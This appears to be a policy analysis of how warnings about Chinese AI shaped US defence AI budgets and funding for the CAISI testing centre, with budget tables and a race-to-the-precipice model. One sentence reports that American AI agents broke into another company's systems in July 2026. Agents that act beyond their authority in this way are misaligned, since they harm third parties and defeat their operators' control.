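CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not test a Soviet missile themselves. Researchers outside the government can also download and run the model, so nobody has to rely on a secret estimate from an agency with a stake in the result, such as an air force that wants more bombers.

AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. A company can copy a model at almost no cost, but the number of copies it can run at once depends on its chips. Measurements also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A defence budget takes more than a year to go from first plans to spending, so the models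 that prompted a request will usually be obsolete before the money arrives.

Those analysts could not learn from test flights how few ICBMs Soviet leaders had decided to deploy, and benchmarks similarly cannot show what China's generals have decided to do with AI. Even testing Chinese models depends on Chinese companies continuing to release them, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

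## What have warnings about China done to military AI budgets?

Warnings about China have raised the Pentagon's budget requests far more than the funding Congress provides. For FY2027 the administration requested about $100 billion for drones and AI computing, and by early December 2026 Congress had not voted for any of it. The largest item, drones, probably reflects the war in Ukraine more than any estimate of China's AI capability.

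### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In March 2021 the commission published a final report of about 750 pages, warning that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within ten years. NSCAI wrote that the American government was "not prepared to defend the United States in the coming AI era".

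This was mostly a forecast, since the commission thought the United States was still ahead. Its vice chair, the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, had also described a danger that did not require a Chinese lead. He asked how the United States would respond if a rival let machines make decisions in battle, and the machines decided badly but faster than people can. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recalled the question in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

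The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted $40 billion immediately as a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow, The Washington Times (2021) reported. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the commission's final report, recommended doubling federal spending on civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. The government had spent just under $1 billion in FY2020.

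The commission's path to $32 billion in FY2026 would have brought spending to $16 billion in FY2025. Actual spending was about $3.3 billion, a fifth of that target, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Spending still more than tripled from FY2020, growing roughly 27 per cent a year. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because the first Trump administration had proposed $1.5 billion for FY2021 before the commission finished its work. To reach $32 billion in FY2026, Congress would have had to increase funding almost tenfold in one year, when CSIS described federal research budgets as shrinking.

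The commission wanted $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025, AIP reported. Whether the Pentagon met that target depends on what counts as AI. The narrow count of $1.8 billion for FY2024 is less than a quarter of the target. GovWin's broad count of $20.9 billion for FY2025 is more than twice the target, but that was a request. The Pentagon's own FY2026 request for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion. Without the aerial drones it was $4 billion, half the commission's target for the year before.

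The commission had more success with legislation than with funding. Congress had already put several of its recommendations into the annual defence authorization before the final report appeared, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. The same act authorized more AI research at the National Science Foundation and three other civilian agencies. But the appropriations subcommittee that funds the foundation also funds NASA and the FBI under a single ceiling. Doubling the foundation's AI budget every year would soon have forced the subcommittee to cut space missions or law enforcement.

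The commission also wanted federal spending on all research and development to reach at least 1 per cent of national income. It noted that the share was 1.3 per cent when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and peaked at 1.86 per cent in 1964, but had fallen to 0.61 per cent by 2017. In the same figures, the share was 0.72 per cent in 1953, so about half of the rise to the 1964 peak came before Sputnik and cannot be credited to the warnings that followed it.

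### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as the best comparable American model on sale at the time, and DeepSeek appeared to have trained it cheaply. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

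After Sputnik, the US government created NASA and paid for science teaching, and few people concluded that rockets were cheap. DeepSeek's success was a less obvious argument for public spending. If a company with a limited supply of advanced chips could get so close to the leaders, perhaps good AI needed less money than people had thought. Investors who sold Nvidia shares were betting on something like this.

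Congress responded to DeepSeek mainly with restrictions. It banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using the company's models, according to The Cipher Brief. The House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted American chips. Members of both parties also backed bills to let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries and to counter the copying of American models. Such measures cost the government very little, so they do not have to compete with other programmes under a spending ceiling.

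Arguments about competition can also help defeat proposed rules. In June 2026, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee said they had rejected a Democratic amendment that would have "stifled AI innovation and weakened America's competitive edge".

### The reconciliation law of 2025

The next large sum for defence came in the Republicans' reconciliation law of July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the sum at about $152 billion, and other published figures range from $150 billion to $157 billion. Republicans were planning a large increase before the DeepSeek scare, although the law passed less than six months after the scare, so a connection is possible. Senator Roger Wicker, who became chairman of the Armed Services Committee in 2025, had published his plan in May 2024, with China as one of several reasons.

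The law provides money specifically for some AI projects, including $450 million to apply AI and autonomy to naval shipbuilding, $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command, and $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems. These three items make up little more than half of one per cent of the defence money. The full AI share must be larger, because broader items in the law also pay for weapons that use AI, but it is hard to work out. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress provided the money for broad purposes and particular weapons, without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line.

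Members of Congress also struggled to find out how the Pentagon was spending the money. In February 2026 some Republicans were already proposing another $450 billion. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, replied that the administration should first explain "how you're spending the first $150 billion", according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026). Representative Betty McCollum, his counterpart in the House, called it "unacceptable" that the Pentagon had taken ten months to explain its plans for the money, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending*.

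Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* reports that the Pentagon also counted $113.3 billion of the reconciliation money as part of its FY2026 request. The $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in that request may therefore overlap with the AI money in the law, so adding the two could count some dollars twice.

The ordinary defence appropriation for FY2026 shows little sign of alarm about Chinese AI. It came to $839 billion, $8.4 billion more than the request, according to Defense Daily's *Final FY ‘26 Defense Spending Bill Has $8.4 Billion Increase*. Mondaq's (2026) summary of the AI provisions lists only one sum for defence: an extra $40 million for work with Britain and Australia on AI, undersea weapons, quantum technology, hypersonic missiles and other fields. The summary leaves out AI that is part of larger weapons programmes, so it understates the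 total. Still, if DeepSeek had set off a rush to fund military AI, the summary would probably include some large new items.

### The request for FY2027

The FY2027 defence request was about $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent more than Congress had provided for FY2026. The administration wanted $350 billion of this through reconciliation, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure.

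The Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them. Almost all of the drone portion was for DAWG, its drone office. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that DAWG tests equipment with American commandos, and that its budget increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

The $46 billion computing figure is less clear. The Congressional Research Service lists only $29.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls its "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", but that amount covers only procurement and research. The other $16.5 billion may be for construction or running costs.

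Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that reconciliation suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to spend the money. This is a fair argument for a data centre, which the government builds only once, although it would need money for electricity, staff and replacement chips every year. The argument is weaker for drones, which crash, wear out and need new software. If DAWG received $54.6 billion one year and $1 billion the next, it could buy a huge fleet and then be unable to maintain it.

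Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican chair of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, had made a similar complaint about the first reconciliation law. According to Roll Call, he told the Senate in January 2026 that "one-time infusions of cash" had left the armed services with urgent shortfalls, which his subcommittee then spent months trying to fix.

### What the committees did with it

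By August, three of the four main defence committees had published bills, and all three gave DAWG only the $1 billion in the ordinary request. They put nothing under the AI Arsenal heading because the ordinary request included no money for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to limit DAWG's spending and the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports it owed Congress.

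The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in June by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. Besides the $1 billion for DAWG, the bill includes $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defences against small drones, according to the committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

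The committee called the funding plan "risky and uncoordinated" because it was split between ordinary appropriations and reconciliation, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) explains. The committee was not disputing how fast China was moving.

Its best example was the F-35 fighter. The administration had requested $7 billion in the ordinary budget for 32 aircraft and $10 billion through reconciliation for 53 more. But budget officials had assumed savings from a long-term contract that Congress had not yet approved, and subtracted them all from the ordinary request. They had also placed the funding for some radars and other parts entirely in one request or the other. The committee calculated that the $7 billion would buy only six aircraft. If reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would be short far more than the 53 aircraft it was meant to fund.

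The committee was willing to spend more on defence. Its bill matched the ordinary request, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats complained that it was $234 billion larger than the FY2026 bill. Congress could approve a record defence budget and still provide almost none of the new AI money, because the administration had put that money in the part of the request least likely to pass. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, had called this a "terrible risk", according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026).

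In November Collins released a draft Senate bill with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force, MeriTalk reports. The House bill provides less than half as much for the same two organizations, $2.4 billion. The Senate bill's $6.2 billion is about 8 per cent of the $75 billion the administration requested.

### Where the money stood in December 2026

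By 30 November Congress had not finished any of the twelve spending bills for FY2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Akin thought the Senate committee would almost certainly never vote on Collins's drafts, which left them as a starting point for negotiations. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports that a stopgap law, with the usual bar on new Pentagon programmes, was funding the government until 11 December. Under that law, DAWG could continue at roughly its old size, but the Pentagon could not begin the AI Arsenal if it counts as a new programme.

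The White House wanted exceptions in the next stopgap funding bill for items including Golden Dome, submarines, munitions, a new battleship and NASA's Moon programme, according to Akin and IBTimes UK. None of the items they name is for drones or AI computing. A list of exceptions is a good guide to what officials think cannot wait, though these accounts may leave out smaller items.

In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to pursue at least $350 billion through reconciliation "regardless of what happens in the midterms", and pointed out that more than $50 billion of it was for unmanned systems, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). After the Republicans lost control of Congress in November, the White House gave up on reconciliation, but its budget director, Russell Vought, said $1.5 trillion was still possible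 through "different vehicles", as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports. Coons expected a total closer to $1 trillion. If he is right, Congress would have to cut its own draft bills before it could add anything for AI.

The table compares the warnings with the money. None of the FY2027 bills in it had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Episode | Warning | Recommended or requested | Authorized | Appropriated |
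|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research, FY2025 | NSCAI: China could take the lead within ten years | $16 billion | Some increases, in the defence act for FY2021 | About $3.3 billion |
| Military AI research, 2025 | NSCAI: the government is not prepared | $8 billion | No single figure | $1.8 billion in FY2024, on a narrow count |
| Reconciliation law, 2025 | DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment" | $113.3 billion of it counted in the FY2026 request | No separate authorization | About $152 billion for all defence, with no AI total |
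| DAWG's drones, FY2027 | China's pace, and drones in recent wars | $54.6 billion | $1 billion in the House and Senate bills | $1 billion in the House bill, $3 billion extra in the Senate draft |
| AI computing, FY2027 | China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | $46 billion | Nothing under this heading | Nothing under this heading in the House bill |
| All defence, FY2027 | China "developing at an enormous pace" | $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon | $1.15 trillion in both bills, including work outside the Pentagon | $1.072 trillion in both bills |

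### Was it China?

Warnings about Chinese AI had been prominent since at least 2021, but the request for DAWG grew about 240-fold in a single year. A fairly constant warning cannot by itself explain that jump. The warnings may still have helped supporters of drones once Republicans began using reconciliation for defence, just as public alarm about Iran and Afghanistan helped supporters of a new aircraft carrier in 1980.

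Trump's goal of $1.5 trillion was public by early February 2026. The intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March, calling China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warning that it aimed to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. The budget request followed on 3 April. The assessment may have helped officials defend the total, but it came too late to be the source of it. Earlier intelligence on China may still have influenced Trump.

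The war with Iran also began too late to explain Trump's goal, but it made interceptors and munitions more urgent. According to Defense One, the United States used up much of its stockpile in the war. The request included $10.9 billion for Patriot interceptors and $10.5 billion for THAAD interceptors through reconciliation. In June 2026 the White House requested a further $67 billion, mainly for the costs of the war. Interceptors and munitions compete with drones and AI for the same money.

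Officials gave different reasons for different parts of the budget. Trump spoke of China. Vought told a House committee that arms makers would not double or triple their capacity without long-term orders, and that the government had to record the cost in the first year (Los Angeles Times, *Trump's budget director defends White House plan for massive boost*, 2026). Hurst, who presented the drone budget, justified it by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and did not rely on a comparison with China's AI. These statements are weak evidence of what moved the officials, because officials choose reasons that they expect to persuade.

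### The example of Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown that cheap drones work, and legislators can see this without understanding AI benchmarks. Scharre estimates that tens of thousands of them are on the front lines. He also describes how Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives, which sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions and largely neutralized the Black Sea fleet.

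Most of the drones used in Ukraine have a human pilot at the controls, and Scharre says they do not really work together. Ukraine is therefore a good argument for buying many cheap drones, but a weaker one for funding AI that lets drones fight as a group. The FY2027 technology request includes $4.5 billion for drones that work together, out of a total of $102.5 billion.

The argument for making drones more independent depends more on what a future war might be like than on the AI gap. An enemy with good jamming equipment could cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and would try to cut the internet connection that many military AI systems now need. China is the most obvious enemy of this kind, particularly in a war over Taiwan. But American forces would want drones that can fly without a link even if Chinese AI were five years behind. The danger comes from Chinese jammers, missiles and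 ships. A smaller AI gap would add to that danger, but it would not be the main reason to buy the drones.

The 2021 commission said that the United States needed more military and civilian AI to stay ahead of China. Funding for civilian AI research reached a fifth of its target, while the request for drones became enormous. Both should have grown quickly if fear of losing the AI race were driving the budget. A war had demonstrated the value of drones, and the president wanted a larger defence budget. Civilian research had no comparable support, and the administration's FY2027 budget would cut health research and many other domestic programmes. The comparison is imperfect because Republicans often prefer defence spending to domestic spending, but it suggests that the warning about AI was not enough on its own to produce large budget increases.

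### Companies and falling prices

Many people who warn about Chinese AI have a financial interest in the response. Eric Schmidt had run Google, which sells AI services. Marc Andreessen's firm has invested in AI companies and in Anduril, which makes military drones. Alexandr Wang, who warned Congress about China's military AI spending, ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

It is harder to show that companies caused the rise. Their interests did not change much between FY2026 and FY2027, when the request for DAWG rose sharply. Companies may have influenced what kind of equipment the Pentagon wanted, or helped persuade Trump to seek a larger total, but their interest in the money does not prove either. Better evidence would be a budget line that appeared soon after a company asked for it and that military planners had previously opposed or ignored.

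Influence also has limits. Anthropic was the first company to put its most advanced AI models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Cipher Brief reports that talks later broke down because Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

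Cheaper technology can raise spending or lower it, because

total spending = price of each drone × number of drones.

A hypothetical army buys 10,000 drones at $50,000 each, for $500 million. The price then falls to $10,000. If the army still wants 10,000, it saves $400 million. If the lower price makes it practical to give every small unit drones, and the army now wants 100,000, it spends $1 billion. The war in Ukraine suggests that armies spend more in total when drones get cheaper, because cheap drones are useful in numbers that would be unaffordable for aircraft. Falling prices therefore probably contributed to the drone request, though only because the war had shown what large numbers could do.

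They cannot account for the $46 billion requested for AI computing, the item most closely connected with the race against China. In January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly on AI was now more dangerous than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief complains that "the budget did not follow". This is right about the money Congress had provided, but the administration's April request did include a very large sum for AI. The committees' bills thus provided no money for the item that warnings about Chinese AI explain best, though they might have provided some if the administration had put it in the ordinary budget.

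### About 1 per cent of the budget

In October 2025, before the FY2027 request, Scharre said that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and he took this as evidence against the idea of an AI arms race. The figure is about right for FY2026 under the Pentagon's broader heading of AI and autonomy, where $13.4 billion is 1.3 per cent of the $1.01 trillion that Congress provided. A narrower count would give a lower share.

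A race could still be under way even if AI takes a small share of military spending, because software is cheap compared with ships and private companies pay for most of the research on advanced AI. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, according to CSIS, many times what the Pentagon spent. An army that uses these companies' models benefits from this investment without paying for most of it.

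Scharre's better argument is that in past military revolutions, the advantage went to the armed forces that found the best way to use a new technology, even if they did not have it first. He therefore calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition". Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, makes a similar point in The Cipher Brief. He thinks the Pentagon has enough AI technology but struggles to turn prototypes into systems that soldiers can trust, partly because it lacks clean data and clear lines of authority. If they are right, a warning that China's models are catching up could lead Congress to buy computers when the armed forces mainly need training and better-organized data.

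The FY2027 request included $102.5 billion for drones, AI computing and related technology. That is 7 per cent of the $1.45 trillion total, up from about 1 per cent in earlier budgets. The Senate's draft bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, about 0.6 per cent of its total. Other parts of the bill also pay for AI, so the full share is higher, but Congress would have to add tens of billions of dollars to bring it close to 7 per cent.

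## What have gap warnings done to AI safety funding?

Warnings about China have probably helped America's main AI testing centre, the government-run CAISI, to survive and to ask for more money, but by early December 2026 they had not brought it a larger appropriation. It received $10 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026. Politicians have also used competition with China as an argument against AI safety rules. When American AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the effect on what members of Congress said was much clearer than any effect on funding.

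### Three years at $10 million

CAISI's appropriation has stayed the same under two presidents and through a change of name, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. If warnings about China had a strong effect on its appropriation, we would expect to see it in FY2026, because Congress settled that budget in the year after DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment".

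Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that went with the FY2026 law. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but not for CAISI. The law passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, but these votes are weak evidence of support for CAISI, because its maximum of $10 million was only about one part in 8,000 of the $78 billion bill.

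CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the government, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Spread over FY2025 and FY2026, the loan brought CAISI's working budget to about $15 million a year. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new award, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, so NIST may have to return part of the loan. Once the loan runs out, CAISI will need about $5 million a year more from Congress to stay the same size.

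### What NIST asked for

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $16.053 million for CAISI on top of "the existing base of $11 million", for a total of $27 million. In June 2026, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) described it in *NIST Budget Update* as an increase from $11 million to $28 million. But Congress had appropriated only $10 million.

The likely explanation is an adjustment for inflation. A hearing paper, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), divides the $17.0 million increase for all of NIST's AI work into $0.947 million of adjustments and $16.053 million for CAISI. Adding both to last year's appropriation gives

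$10.000 million + $0.947 million = $10.947 million, or about $11 million

$10.947 million + $16.053 million = $27.000 million

The total matches exactly, although neither NIST nor the committee sets out this calculation. If it is right, the $28 million would be a small error, because it adds the whole $17.0 million to a base that already includes the $0.947 million. But the adjustment covers inflation for all $56 million of NIST's AI work, and CAISI's proportional share would be only about $0.17 million. NIST may have credited the whole adjustment to CAISI for convenience.

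The percentage increase depends more on the starting figure than on the $1 million difference between the final figures. A rise from $10 million to $28 million is 180 per cent, while a rise from CAISI's working budget of $15 million to $27 million is 80 per cent.

About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". With the increase, NIST would add 34 posts and publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year by 2029 instead of five. The testing money is clearly AI safety funding. The other $5 million is harder to classify, because checking a model's political values does not show whether it is reliable or under control.

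The administration requested a programme increase for only one part of NIST, CAISI. The request would cut NIST's total from $1,847 million to $854 million, although two-thirds of the cut comes from leaving out one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Cybersecurity research would lose $4.5 million.

The race with China cannot by itself explain this exception, because NIST used the same argument for programmes it proposed to cut. Its submission describes "a battle for global leadership" in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, yet the request raised funding for AI while cutting quantum work by 32 per cent and biotechnology by 35 per cent. The president's particular interest in AI may explain the difference, as may the fact that companies were releasing new models every few months.

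Even the full increase would be tiny by military standards. The administration requested $46 billion for military AI computing in the same year, about 1,700 times CAISI's $27 million.

### The House and Senate bills

The House Appropriations Committee approved its commerce, justice and science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee released a bill in November, marked as a draft for use in preparing the committee's debate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), so it still needed several votes to become law.

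The table compares these bills with the request. It includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of advanced technology, because the same bill funds it. The figures come from NIST, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

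| | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | $1,847 million | $854 million | $1,300 million | $1,100 million |
| NIST laboratory programmes | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million | Not given separately |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $27 million | No figure in the summary | No figure in the summary |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235 million | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million |

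The two NIST totals are hard to compare because $275 million of the House figure is for local projects that members requested. The line for laboratory programmes is more useful because it includes CAISI. The House committee gave these programmes $4 million less than the administration wanted and $119 million less than in FY2026. It could still fund the whole increase for CAISI, but only by cutting NIST's other laboratories slightly more than the administration had proposed.

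The House committee did spend more on competition with China elsewhere in the bill. Its summary has a heading that begins "Counters China", and the bill nearly doubles the export-control bureau's budget. The $215 million increase is more than thirteen times the increase requested for CAISI, though not all of it is for AI, since the bureau controls many goods besides AI chips. It still suggests that when appropriators act on a warning about China, they prefer keeping technology away from a rival to testing technology at home.

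Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee opposed the cuts to research, but used much the same language. Their *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* calls the cuts an attack on "America's scientific and economic competitiveness".

None of these sums was available by early December. The stopgap law, signed on 2 September, kept spending largely at FY2026 levels (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). Under the usual terms of such a law, CAISI would continue to be funded at a rate of about $10 million a year.

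### A bill to authorize $20 million

CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Department, so a future secretary could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

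Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, but the committee approved the lower figure.

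That figure is below the $27 million the president requested. If the bill became law unchanged, appropriators who wanted to fund the whole request would have to exceed the authorization, and a member could object under House rules. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study of CAISI's status and funding but lets the commerce secretary decide whether to carry it out.

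The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is broader and would authorize more money, $100 million a year for CAISI from FY2027 to FY2029, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Congress would still have to pass an appropriation before any money was provided. The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, so supporters of AI safety might gain a much better funded testing centre but lose state rules they value.

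Estimates of what CAISI needs fall on both sides of these figures. IFP calculated in May 2026 that a limited version would cost $26 million a year, close to the president's request, and that a version able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The limited version would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would leave out many secondary duties and could do little with industry or foreign partners. IFP wants CAISI to have more money, so it has reason to count CAISI's duties generously, but it published its assumptions, which include technical salaries of about $195,000. NIST budgeted no more than about $169,000 for its most senior scientists in its own request, so it may have trouble filling the posts.

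### Arguing from an American lead and from danger

Since 2025, arguments for funding CAISI have mixed concern about America's lead over other countries with concern about what AI systems might do or help people do.

The renamed institute, CAISI, was to put competition first. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI was to assess foreign systems, report on international competition and protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad. But it would also keep much of the old institute's work, including testing for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

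NIST's FY2027 request similarly opens with American "dominance over foreign competitors" and then lists hacking, chemical and biological threats, and weaknesses in Chinese models.

The letter that outside groups sent to House appropriators on 21 April 2026 gives more space to the dangers of AI (ARI, 2026). Its 26 signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, included AI safety groups, universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. The letter does not name China, but it begins by arguing that NIST's work is critical to keeping America's "edge" in AI. It discusses measuring the risks of AI systems and protecting the public from harm only later.

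| Document | On an American lead | On danger |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce, 2025 | American dominance of AI standards, and tracking of foreign competition | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors in foreign systems |
| NIST, FY2027 request | Dominance over foreign competitors | Hacking, chemical and biological threats, flaws in Chinese models |
| ARI, April 2026 | Keeping the American edge | Risks of AI systems in general, and harm to the public |

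None of the three mentions that an American system might act against its developers' wishes. Most of the dangers they name involve a hostile person or government. That choice probably made the request easier to support, because a legislator who distrusts talk of AI safety may still want to know whether a Chinese model has a backdoor.

Congressional committees mostly wrote about the US lead in AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its support for AI research as a way "to enhance American competitiveness". In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Babin presented the package containing H.R. 9363 as a step towards "securing America's leadership in artificial intelligence".

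The new wording did not raise the appropriation, which stayed at $10 million after the change of name. Its main benefit may have been to keep the centre open. Lutnick's statement was hostile to safety regulation, and a body still called the AI Safety Institute would have been an obvious target for an administration that was cutting civilian research, though nobody can check what would have happened under the old name. The outside groups' letter cannot have caused the FY2027 increase, because the administration sent its request to Congress on 3 April, more than two weeks before the groups wrote the letter.

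### The race as an argument against safety

The same rivalry can make work on safety look like a handicap. If the United States is in a race with China, a rule that delays an American company by three months appears to give China a three-month gain. Lutnick's statement applied this reasoning to regulation in general, and Republican appropriators used it in June 2026 when they rejected a Democratic amendment on AI.

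In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises the argument. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each country removes safeguards because it fears that the other will gain an advantage. He argues that this achieves very little because AI capabilities spread so quickly that any lead is short. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Weak rules, in his view, also make it easier for hostile groups to obtain tools for propaganda or biological weapons. He concludes that if both countries remove safeguards, neither gains a lasting lead and both end up with less safe systems.

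Abiri's point about short leads has two weaknesses. He relies partly on benchmark percentages, which showed the gap between American and Chinese models falling from 9 to 2 per cent in about a year. Such percentages can make the gap look much smaller than it is. Even a lead of a few months could also matter if AI soon speeds up its own development. His argument about security is stronger because it holds whoever is ahead.

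Other critics worry about safety work that adapts too well to the language of national security. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have used a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk. Engineers who build nuclear plants or aircraft controls must show that the chance of a dangerous failure is below an agreed limit. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have replaced such methods with looser tests of their own but kept the word "safety". As a result, they argue, armed forces may adopt AI systems that would fail the standards for other military equipment.

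CAISI's budget gives this criticism some support. NIST measures the results of the new money by how many evaluation reports it publishes, and it sets no limit on the risk a model may pose. But people who accept the security argument can reasonably reply that without it, there might be no government centre testing these models at all, and that tests for hacking ability are useful even if the official reason for funding them is competition. A budget increase also does not prevent Congress from setting stricter limits later. The danger is that legislators may think they have dealt with safety once they have paid for some testing.

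### How a smaller lead can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the disagreement more exact with a mathematical model of teams racing to build a very powerful AI. In a simple version, each of two teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will work without a disaster. Taking more care slows a team down, so the team with the higher skill minus s wins.

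A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by its rival at 1 – e, where e is the hostility between them. Both teams know that the leader's skill is greater by Δ.

The team that is behind can win only by choosing a safety level below s – Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning in this way is worth at most s – Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 – e) × s. It will therefore not try to overtake as long as

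(1 – e) × s ≥ s – Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ ÷ e

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. The table uses invented numbers.

| Lead (Δ) | Hostility (e) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

If a capability-gap warning lowers both sides' estimate of the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent, even if the warning is wrong. A warning that makes the two sides more hostile has a similar effect, even if the lead stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race can become more dangerous when the sides know more about each other's capabilities.

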